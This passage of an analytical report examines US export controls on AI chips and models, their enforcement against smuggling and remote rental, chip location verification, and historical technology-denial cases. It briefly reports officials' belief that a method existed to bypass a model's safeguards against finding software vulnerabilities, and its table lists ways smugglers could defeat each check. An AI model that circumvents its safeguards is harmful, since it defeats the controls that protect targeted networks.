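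Anthropic does not show how it arrived at the range, but it cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. At the growth rates above, that advantage would give a lead of about 14 months if nothing could be copied, while a 24-month lead would require 56 times as much compute. If methods improved only twofold a year, the 11-fold advantage would give a lead of about 18 months. The lower half of Anthropic's range is therefore possible on compute alone. But even 12 months looks optimistic, because Anthropic's proposals would not stop Chinese researchers from reading papers or rediscovering methods.

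The London think tank Chatham House doubts that chip controls can secure a lasting lead. Its paper *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the policy rests on an outdated assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Developers now also improve models through better algorithms and designs, and by running them more efficiently. The paper's main example is DeepSeek, which released a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals.

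The short lags in the table support Chatham House's claim that chip controls alone cannot keep Chinese models far behind. The DeepSeek example is weaker support, since the company trained its V3 model on H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. Chatham House also accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute. It recommends further controls, including restrictions on what users can ask a model to do and at what scale, checks on who uses leading systems through the cloud, and compute thresholds for training, which are themselves a limit on computing power.

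### Running a copied model takes chips

If two countries have the same model and one has five times as many equivalent chips, that country can run about five times as many copies or let each copy work longer on a problem. Distillation and theft do not remove this advantage.

Chatham House argues that countries increasingly benefit from AI by spreading it through the economy, but wide use requires a great many chips for inference, which weakens part of its case. Anthropic's pessimistic scenario also depends on chips. In it, China gets American chips through licences, smuggling and rental, which lets it export its own older chips and win customers in poorer countries.

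Cheaper models could make up for some of the shortage. AISI calculated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If prices were proportional to compute, V4-Pro would use about a seventieth as much as the Anthropic models. But prices also reflect profit margins and subsidies, and V4-Pro didn't get as far in the attack.

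At these costs, a lead in chips gives little protection when a government wants to use a copied model against only a few dozen networks, because that takes little compute. How soon a rival gets a comparable model then matters much more than how many chips it owns. Open weights make the problem permanent because, as AISI points out, a developer cannot withdraw them or stop users from removing the safeguards.

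### Controls on models and their weights

The United States briefly tried to control AI models as well as chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS was to refuse applications by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). About 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could perform that many operations in three months.

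The requirement would have affected companies that wanted to send their own weights to foreign data centres. It would not have stopped distillation, in which no weights move, or theft, since a thief would not apply for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the requirement and removed it in November 2026 with most of the rest of the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

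Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had used a different power to restrict two models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

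*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic said officials believed there was a method for bypassing the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. It called the order disproportionate and said the method had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

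The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and by 30 June the department had lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The legal precedent may matter for longer. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat an AI model as a controlled item and access over a network as an export. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has challenged the order in court.

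If the courts accept this interpretation, the government could also use it against distillation, which depends on access to a model's answers. But a worldwide order would also harm allies. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning in June. A ban on Chinese users alone would do less damage, but American companies would have to identify those users, and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories already use fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions.

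## How well can the controls be enforced?

BIS can make smuggling slower and more expensive but is unlikely to stop it. Its budget is small compared with the trade it supervises, and the law rarely holds a seller responsible for what happens to a chip after resale. Congress seems likely to require location checks or similar safeguards on exported chips, which would make diversion easier to detect. Location checks would do little about rented chips, because they cannot show who is using a chip.

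### What BIS has to work with

The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027. That money would have to cover controls on all goods with both civilian and military uses, not just AI chips. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), even the full amount would leave the agency short of resources, and its technology is outdated.

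The table compares the request with some of the trade flows described in earlier sections.

| Trade | Value | Multiple of the BIS request |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese purchases from the five leading toolmakers, 2024 | $38 billion | 84 |
| Malaysian GPU imports, January to April 2025 | $6.45 billion | 14 |
| Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia GPUs, 2023 to November 2025 | $4.6 billion | 10 |
| Servers bought by the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case, 2024 and 2025 | $2.5 billion | 6 |

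BIS can check a sample of shipments, so these ratios don't prove that it has too little money. But checking even a sample is slow, because in an end-use check an officer visits the buyer's site, usually in another country, to see whether the goods are there and being used as declared.

The officer also needs to know how many chips should be there. BIS can look up what exporters have shipped to a buyer, but those records do not show what the buyer still holds. Only data centres that BIS has approved in advance under a special programme must keep inventory logs, and they report to BIS twice a year.

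*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a general weakness of the controls. They depend on someone being able to verify how buyers use chips and detect diversion through third countries, but they do not provide the means to do either.

### What a seller has to know

Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller resells their chips, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert them. A company cannot escape liability by avoiding information. If an order has "red flags", such as a quantity that makes no sense for the buyer's business, the seller must ask questions. BIS forbids "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips.

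In practice, the standard protects companies near the start of the supply chain. A few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, supply many small resellers around the world, so a company can ask its own customer reasonable questions and still not learn where the chips will end up.

Foreign resellers are liable too, because US export rules still apply to the goods abroad. BIS can impose civil penalties on them on its own, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to indict the suspects and bring them to the United States. One of the three defendants in the Supermicro case is still a fugitive.

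The November 2026 rule on remote access goes further and presumes knowledge when a data centre refuses to identify its customers. A similar presumption for resales would give Nvidia and the server makers a stronger reason to track their products through resales, though it would also slow legitimate sales.

### Ten ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten methods that governments and companies could put in place within about a year. Some verify where a chip is, and others verify who is buying it or what customers use it for. The table gives their ratings of how effective each method is and how much access it needs to a company's premises or private records.

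| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | How a smuggler or customer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Location** | | | |
| Tracing export documents | Low | Low | Forge the documents |
| On-site inspection | High | High | Show replicas or swap serial numbers |
| Inspection by fixed video cameras | Medium | Moderate | Feed in fake video |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Moderate | Stage the site or fake the video |
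| Random requests to return a chip | High | Moderate | Send a replica or relabelled chip |
| Timing a chip's reply | High | Low | Relay the signal, or keep the chip offline |
| **User** | | | |
| Enhanced customer checks | Medium | Low | Hide the real owner |
| Audits of those checks | Medium | Low | Leave customers out of the reports |
| **Use** | | | |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Low | Set up a plausible front company |
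| Auditing how much compute each customer gets | Medium | Moderate | Split the work among several cloud companies |

A "high" rating means even a well-funded buyer with state backing would find the method hard to evade. The two researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

They considered cost in choosing the methods but did not rate it separately. They would reserve on-site inspections, which take the most labour, for risky exports. Video is cheaper. Timing replies would cost chipmakers less than $1 million to develop and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. At about $31,000 per chip, $12.5 million would buy only about 400 chips.

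BIS could hand much of the work to exporters or independent auditors, but it would first have to create a system for accrediting auditors.

### What the checks would catch

An inspector who tried to switch on a few of the alleged replica servers in the Supermicro case would probably have discovered the fraud. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works, and suggest cryptographically verifying a running chip's identity as a stronger check.

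Random return requests would make this kind of fraud harder to sustain. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If an operator has diverted a fraction f of its chips and cannot get them back in time, the chance that n requests reveal at least one missing chip is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

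Nvidia's catalogue did not account for about 37% of Megaspeed's imported GPUs. If an operator had diverted that share, ten requests would have a 99% chance of revealing it. If it had diverted only 1%, BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95% chance. A smuggler might fly a single chip back from southern China within 48 hours, but doing this repeatedly would be expensive and conspicuous.

The requests would be a modest burden on honest operators. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year because of faults, so data centres already have procedures for removing chips. But there is no central register of chips, and keeping one accurate after chips are resold would require help from foreign companies and governments.

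Customer checks are most useful against newly formed shell companies. An exporter would collect the names of a buyer's owners and directors, then use specialised software to look for links to restricted companies. These checks happen before the sale, so they cannot show what the buyer does later. They are also weaker against a cloud company that runs a real data centre and diverts only some of its chips, because most of what it tells the exporter is true.

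Only checks on use address rental directly. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report the total computing each customer receives:

operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of use × number of chips

This total helps show whether a customer could have trained a large model. The November rule, which came after the paper, limits the computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese companies, so an auditor would mainly need to know how many chips those customers could use at once. To detect a customer that stayed below the limit by renting from several unconnected operators, cloud companies would have to share customer information, as banks do to detect fraud.

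Auditors could also try to infer what customers are doing from a data centre's power and network use. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. A meter built into the chip would be harder to evade. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop one and another four to deploy it widely, so it could not help much before the early 2030s.

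### Timing a chip's reply

Some advanced AI chips contain a unique cryptographic key. To check a chip's location, a "landmark" server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The signature proves which chip answered. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time taken also limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

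Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km.

Suppose a company claims that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. If a chip replies to the landmark in 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. A reply in 40 milliseconds would not show whether the claim is true, since the chip could be in Shenzhen or on a slow network in Kuala Lumpur.

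A fast reply can also disprove the company's claim. If the chip answered a landmark in Taipei in 10 milliseconds, it could not be in Kuala Lumpur, more than 3,000 km away. A smuggler could avoid detection by delaying the reply, but a distant chip cannot answer faster than the signal can travel. The safest approach is therefore to require a fast reply to a landmark near the declared site.

A smuggler has some room to cheat because network delays vary. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could receive the verifier's request, forward it to a chip in Shenzhen and pass back the signed answer, which would add about 25 milliseconds at fibre speed. But the verifier has to allow enough time for the slowest honest replies, and Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) explain in *5G CATS* that every extra millisecond it allows can hide about 100 km of relay.

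One proposal is to put a 5G radio inside the chip package, so that the chip's reply avoids the owner's computer and network equipment. In simulations, round trips over ordinary 5G varied by 39 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of about 3,900 km. A low-latency service reduced the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, which could still hide a relay of about 260 km. The simulations covered only one device on an otherwise idle network. The design also could not be added to chips already sold.

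Timing shows only roughly where a chip is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but may not show whether it is in Singapore or in one of the data centres just across the Malaysian border.

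The check also reveals almost nothing about a chip that doesn't respond. The chip could be in storage, switched off, broken, or running in China on a network cut off from the landmark servers. A missing response would be more informative if BIS set a deadline for new chips to check in. If half of a large order never did, inspectors would have a good reason to visit.

Rajaraman and colleagues would go further and make the chip stop computing unless it keeps passing the location check. An owner could then no longer hide a chip by disconnecting it. But whoever controlled the check could shut down the data centre, which makes the security objections to tracking much stronger.

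### Nvidia's software and the objections to a mandate

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025 as an optional service. A program on the server sends Nvidia data about each chip's condition, and cryptographic checks confirm the chip's identity. The software can also indicate which country a chip is in. Tom's Hardware pointed out that making the software optional could limit its value against smugglers, who would not install it.

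On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the tool is free and Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites after delivery. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that customers will be able to use the tool to verify their chips' location for BIS audits.

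The requirement is a useful step but leaves large gaps. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is less than 2% of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. Nvidia has given no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has disclosed no penalty for companies that refuse. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an operator can disable or remove software running on its own machines.

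Older chips may be another gap in enforcement. Researchers have demonstrated a simple location check on H100s, but Voltgrid News relays a report that Nvidia's software can verify identity only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Most chips smuggled before 2025 were older than these.

Nvidia had opposed a legal requirement for location checks. It responded to earlier proposals for tracking hardware by saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. An industry group that includes Nvidia called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, Eastland reports. But MIT Technology Review reported, according to Newsroom America, that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster that tracking was technically doable. Nvidia's use of the software now makes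 it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, though a tool that works for willing customers may still fail against smugglers.

The security objection is more serious. Any feature that outsiders can reach gives hackers another target, and an attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify its results. Buyers may also fear that the US government could use the feature to disable their chips, and may choose Chinese ones instead. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors in the H20. Supporters can reply that a chip only has to sign a number to prove its location, which doesn't let anyone turn it off. According to the headline of Wccftech's report, Nvidia confirmed that its software has no "kill switch".

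Privacy depends on what the software collects. A location check needs only a chip's identity and the time the chip takes to reply, and Avellar and Grunewald rate it as not invasive. Fleet Intelligence collects much more data about how the chips are running, which customers may reasonably not want to share with their supplier. A law could limit the required data to identity and location.

Running the checks would cost little compared with the chips, but compliance also takes staff time. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American company that resells Nvidia's products in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He said his company would gladly adopt the software if it helped those customers get approval.

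### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The bill gained momentum in November after reports that Nvidia's chief executive had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scandal increased support in both parties for tighter export controls.

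Like the MATCH Act, it is due to become part of the annual defence bill. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text when Eastland reported their agreement in early December 2026, and both chambers still had to pass the bill.

The version the committee approved gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the act becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. If the president signed the act at the end of December, the requirement could take effect as late as the end of 2027. The requirement applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would probably not cover a chip already in a foreign data centre unless the owner moved or sold it.

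The department could also choose something other than location software. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that periodic on-site audits would satisfy the March version. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that "periodic" inspections are too weak because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The Supermicro replicas are an example of such preparation. The wording does not rule out surprise visits, so the department could require them in its regulations.

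The act would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that stay where they are supposed to be. A separate measure in the same package, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions against remote access. These could give BIS's November rule a firmer legal basis, which Nvidia now says it supports.

### Countries whose cooperation matters

Malaysia and Singapore matter most because they have large data-centre industries and appear in several of the main smuggling cases. Thailand, Indonesia, Taiwan and Vietnam also appear in cases or trade records. American officials generally need a host government's help to inspect a site, obtain company records or question witnesses. Local prosecutors can also charge people whom the United States cannot easily extradite, as Taiwanese prosecutors did when they indicted nine people over smuggled B300s.

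In 2026 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, addressing the risk in Southeast Asia without waiting for local enforcement. Nvidia then stopped shipments to all four countries, Tom's Hardware reports. Nvidia also warned neoclouds to keep Chinese clients below half of their business, in line with BIS's claim that the older rules already covered data centres with more than 50% Chinese use.

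Stopping shipments prevents new diversion while it lasts, but it also penalises honest buyers. Rudometkin told Martin that he worried about "vilifying an entire region". Host governments may be less willing to help if cooperating doesn't make chips easier to get. BIS could offer faster licences to countries that open their sites and customs records to inspectors, which would give those governments a direct reason to catch smugglers.

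### What partial enforcement achieves

Even when enforcement does not stop a shipment, it raises the premium that Chinese buyers pay. Avellar and Grunewald argue that several imperfect checks can be effective in combination. If three independent checks each had a 30% chance of exposing a shipment, together they would have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³). The combined chance would be lower if the same trick defeated more than one check.

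Delay also reduces a shipment's value relative to what other buyers are installing when it arrives. Sales of computing power are growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a shipment that arrives six months late has about 63% of the relative value it would have had on time, and one that arrives a year late has about 40%.

Smuggling chips for a large cluster is particularly risky because it usually takes many shipments. If each shipment had a 5% chance of exposing the scheme, a smuggler would have a 60% chance of completing ten shipments and a 36% chance of completing twenty. Smugglers can send fewer, larger shipments, but big orders attract attention. A Chinese developer that relies on smugglers may therefore have to settle for a smaller cluster, or combine different chips that work less efficiently together.

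Smuggled clusters may also be less reliable without Nvidia's support, although the supercomputing study suggests that chip failures alone are manageable. At the study's replacement rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 45 new ones a year, which a buyer could keep in reserve. Chips may fail more often in heavily used training clusters.

These effects are weakest for small buyers. A research institute that wants a few dozen chips needs only one successful delivery, can tolerate months of delay, and may not care much about paying double.

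## How long did earlier attempts to deny technology hold?

Rivals also got hold of technology that earlier controls were meant to deny them. Britain tried to keep its textile machinery at home in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, and the United States tried to keep the design of the atomic bomb secret. Rivals made their first working copies within about 4 to 21 years. Producing advanced machines in quantity and keeping up with new ones were much harder, and the Soviet computer industry was still well behind in the late 1980s.

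### Britain's textile machines

*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws that Britain passed between 1695 and 1799 to stop skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from being exported. An Irish law of 1785 set a £500 fine and a year in prison for persuading a textile worker to emigrate. The laws covered people as well as machines because there were few reliable textbooks or journals. According to a history published by Grove Atlantic, the most effective way to steal an innovation was to bribe a skilled workman to leave his employer.

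Simple machines spread abroad quickly. In 1770, James Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny, which let one worker spin several threads at once. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774 and had built the first known jenny in Philadelphia by the following year. The spinning mule was more complicated, and when one arrived in Philadelphia from England in 1783, Hague could not put it together. Jeremy concludes that a new kind of machine was of little use at first without a mechanic who understood it.

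Samuel Slater, one such mechanic, trained in a cotton mill in Derbyshire, where he read in a newspaper that Pennsylvania was paying people who could build textile machinery. He left for America and settled in Rhode Island. By the end of 1790, a mill at Pawtucket was spinning cotton on water-powered machines he had built from memory, based on a design Richard Arkwright had patented in 1769. That same year, William Pollard applied for an American patent on his own version of Arkwright's machine. It apparently had only two of the original's four pairs of rollers, which would have seriously limited how far it could draw out the thread.

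British experts disagreed about how much the bans achieved. In 1824 the London engineer Henry Maudslay told a parliamentary committee that the French could copy the improved machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Several textile manufacturers replied that copying required a full-size machine, and the millwright William Fairbairn said the French had obtained English machines but "failed in setting them to work". According to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, many industrialists opposed the bans, partly because they lost sales and partly because they expected foreigners to try harder to develop their own machines. Nvidia now makes much the same argument about chips.

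Parliament lifted the bans on emigration in 1824 and 1825 and the remaining controls on machinery in 1843. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) found that the policy had by then become contradictory and impossible to enforce. But the repeal dates don't establish when Britain lost its lead. The American manufacturer Zachariah Allen was still collecting plans of British machines in 1825, so Britain was evidently still producing designs worth copying 35 years after Slater's mill opened.

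### CoCom and the copied IBM computers

The Western allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It was not based on a treaty, and only the United States among its 17 members controlled re-exports, according to Galeev and Sastry in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

The Soviet bloc obtained Western technology through espionage, smuggling and legal purchases. The National Academies' 1987 *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* describes Richard Mueller, a West German smuggler who reportedly had more than 75 companies at one point. In 1983 he tried to send seven American VAX computers, which could help engineers design chips, to the Soviet Union through South Africa and West Germany. Authorities seized much of the equipment, but some reached the Soviet Union.

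In the largest copying project, the Soviet Union and its allies used the basic design of IBM's System/360 for their own family of computers, called Ryad. Every System/360 model could run programs written for the smaller ones, so customers could upgrade without rewriting their software. System/360 went into production in 1964 and 1965, and Ryad in 1972.

Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, explains that the engineers of the Soviet Ryad computers reproduced IBM's instruction set but used their own components and manufacturing methods. The shared instruction set let them use software that had taken IBM and its customers tens of thousands of working years to write. The project employed several hundred thousand people and still took as long as IBM's original. By 1979 several thousand Ryads were in use.

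The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) found that IBM's technical documents had helped the Ryad project more than IBM's machines had. It estimated that the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind in the mid-1970s and predicted that the gap would grow. It said the bloc would be using computers in the late 1980s comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of roughly 15 years.

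Later estimates also put the Soviets well behind. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at anywhere from three years for memory devices to more than ten for magnetic storage. These figures compare when each side first delivered similar products, and the agency thought that counting quantity and quality would add several years. In 1987 the National Academies panel estimated a gap of 5 to 10 years for most technology with both civilian and military uses, and saw no sign that it was closing. The estimates cover different products, so they cannot show exactly how the lag changed.

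### Why Soviet computing stayed behind

Copying a proven design reduced the risk of failure, but Soviet engineers had to wait for it to succeed in the West. IBM had introduced its next family, the System/370, by the time the first Ryads went into production.

The Soviet economy also made improvement difficult. Goodman writes that planners rewarded factories for the number of machines they built, while users often had to do their own repairs and write most of their own software. American manufacturers had to satisfy their customers, who prompted many of their technical advances.

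Low output made it harder for Soviet chipmakers to learn from mistakes. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. American manufacturers said, either to the agency's analysts or publicly, that mass production helped them quickly find the steps that ruined the most chips.

Even a complete foreign factory could fall far short of its planned output. In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought a plant from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, a durable type suited to military use, in Yerevan. The plant could supposedly produce 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, under 5% of its capacity. The CIA's source blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company stopped making this kind of memory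 in 1976, the year it handed over the plant.

CoCom's embargo explains only part of the Soviet lag. Several countries in the bloc legally bought small and medium-sized System/360 computers, and Goodman thinks the Soviets made poor use of much of the technology they could get. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. The Soviet computer industry would probably have lagged even without an embargo, though nobody can say by how much.

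### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sales

The National Academies panel thought that smuggling a few units of most products had little military significance. It made an exception for "keystone equipment", machines that a country can use to make large quantities of other things.

The best-known example involves four Japanese milling machines for shaping ship propellers. A Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB bought them in April 1981 for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. Toshiba Machine supplied the machines, and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied their computer controls. Smoother propellers make a submarine quieter and harder to detect.

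Galeev and Sastry report that the Japanese trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict, while its Norwegian counterpart listed the exports as spare parts for a civilian plant. The sellers therefore did not need a chain of front companies. The suppliers kept updating the software at Soviet sites until 1984.

Galeev and Sastry credit the sales with making Soviet submarines quieter. The contribution of these four machines is hard to judge because they were part of a much larger trade. Norwegian police found that companies in France, Britain, Italy and West Germany had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Some of those machines also helped make submarine propellers.

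The United States imposed sanctions on the suppliers after the sales came to light, but the Soviet Union already had the machines. Nearly three years later, another National Academies study found that Japan seemed committed to much stricter enforcement.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later, on 29 August 1949. The Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium design, which two spies had supplied separately. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay based on several histories of the period, says spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The US government also published a general account of its bomb project days after the attack on Hiroshima.

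The spies could not supply the nuclear material. One delivered a 162-microgram sample of uranium-235, but a bomb needs kilograms. Most of the work in the American project had gone into producing this material, and the Soviet Union had to build its own plants to produce it.

Historians disagree about how much time the spying saved. David Holloway, whom the essay quotes, estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. On that estimate, the American monopoly would have lasted six or seven years instead of four. Michael Gordin considers it an open question whether the spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to check everything so laboriously, though he accepts that it removed a lot of uncertainty. The essay sides with Holloway, arguing that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but regards his figure as an informed guess.

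Even a delay of a few years could matter a great deal. In 1948, Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the United States.

### How far AI chips fit the pattern

The table shows how long it took to make the first working copy in four of these examples.

| Technology | Original | First working copy | Delay |
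|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | Patented 1770 | Philadelphia, by 1775 | 5 years |
| Arkwright's spinning machine | Patented 1769 | Rhode Island, 1790 | 21 years |
| IBM System/360 | In production by 1965 | Soviet bloc, 1972 | 7 years |
| Plutonium bomb | Tested 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |

Countries denied a technology often obtained designs and individual machines anyway, but they still had to learn, slowly, how to produce it in quantity. The closest parallel in AI is China's effort to make its own chips, because a fab also needs servicing and practical knowledge.

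A smuggled AI chip arrives ready to use, whereas the spinning mule that reached Philadelphia was useless until someone could assemble it. Smuggling can therefore increase China's computing power within weeks of delivery, much faster than stolen designs could increase Soviet computer production.

The benefit of smuggling AI chips also fades faster, because a propeller mill can do useful work for many years while an AI chip falls behind newer chips within a few. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, smugglers would have to deliver almost 16 times as much after three years (2.5³) to supply the same share of new computing power. Chipmaking tools are more like the Toshiba machines, because each one can help produce chips for years. An AI model trained on smuggled chips can also outlast them, since its owner can run it on later hardware.

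The nuclear case is a better guide to tasks with a fixed standard, such as breaking into a particular network. The Soviet Union needed a bomb that worked, even if American bombs were better. Stolen information also helped the Soviets get around a shortage of materials. The Western allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, but the plutonium design worked with the poorer ore the Soviets had. Methods that let developers train good models on fewer chips could similarly weaken chip controls. But if progress depends mainly on using more computing power, spying is likely to matter less, according to the essay.

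Chris McGuire, who worked on the original chip controls in the Biden White House, expects them to have more effect as the best models need more chips. His colleague Sebastian Mallaby replied in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, that a lead of three to six months may matter less than how quickly each country puts AI to use. Soviet computing gives McGuire's view some support, since the Soviet Union copied successfully but still fell behind a fast-moving industry.

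But China has several advantages that the Soviet Union lacked. Galeev and Sastry point to its export markets, control of rare earths, and success in recruiting specialists from companies such as ASML and TSMC. Chinese chip companies also compete for customers, which should help them avoid some of the problems Goodman found in Soviet factories. The United States has no equivalent of CoCom and has to persuade allies while the competition is already under way. The Soviet record therefore probably makes catching up look harder than it will be for China.

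### Why three cases do not give a base rate

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on AI and economic competition, states that "commanding technological leads have always eroded", and gives British machinery and American semiconductors as examples. A few examples cannot establish what always happens. Even if every lead does erode, the consequences are very different depending on whether that takes ten years or a century.

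These three cases are not a random sample. Historians have studied them closely because they involved important technologies and dramatic leaks. Attempts that succeeded quietly, or that protected technology few wanted, are less likely to become famous. Two of the cases are also not independent, because the Soviet Union was the recipient in both.

Three cases would be too few to show how often leads leak, even if they had been chosen at random. If all three leads had leaked, the true share could still be as low as 37%, because at that rate all three would leak about 5% of the time (0.37³).

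The end dates of these cases also mark different kinds of events. The nuclear monopoly ended with a single test, but CoCom closed while its members were still ahead in computing, and Britain still had its lead when it repealed its bans. To calculate a useful base rate, researchers would first have to list past attempts to deny technology, including obscure and successful ones, then apply the same definition of failure to each.

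## What does the need to police loopholes show, and how long can a leaking lead last?

There is no historical base rate for how often technological leads leak, so an estimate of how long the compute lead will last has to start from evidence about the lead itself. The constant policing of loopholes shows that some of the advantage will probably reach China, but estimates of the actual flow are a better guide to how much. By the end of 2025, smuggling had cut the rest of the world's lead over China in computing power from about 17:1 to about 11:1. If China added no chips, the rest of the world could restore the earlier ratio in about six months at recent growth rates. But China is adding chips, so how long the lead lasts depends mostly on how fast each side's computing power grows.

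### From policing to leakage

The argument that policing implies leakage has four steps:

1. Policing costs money.
2. A government will pay for it only if it expects people to try to get around the rules.
3. No enforcement stops every attempt.
4. The chance that some of the advantage passes to the rival is therefore above zero.

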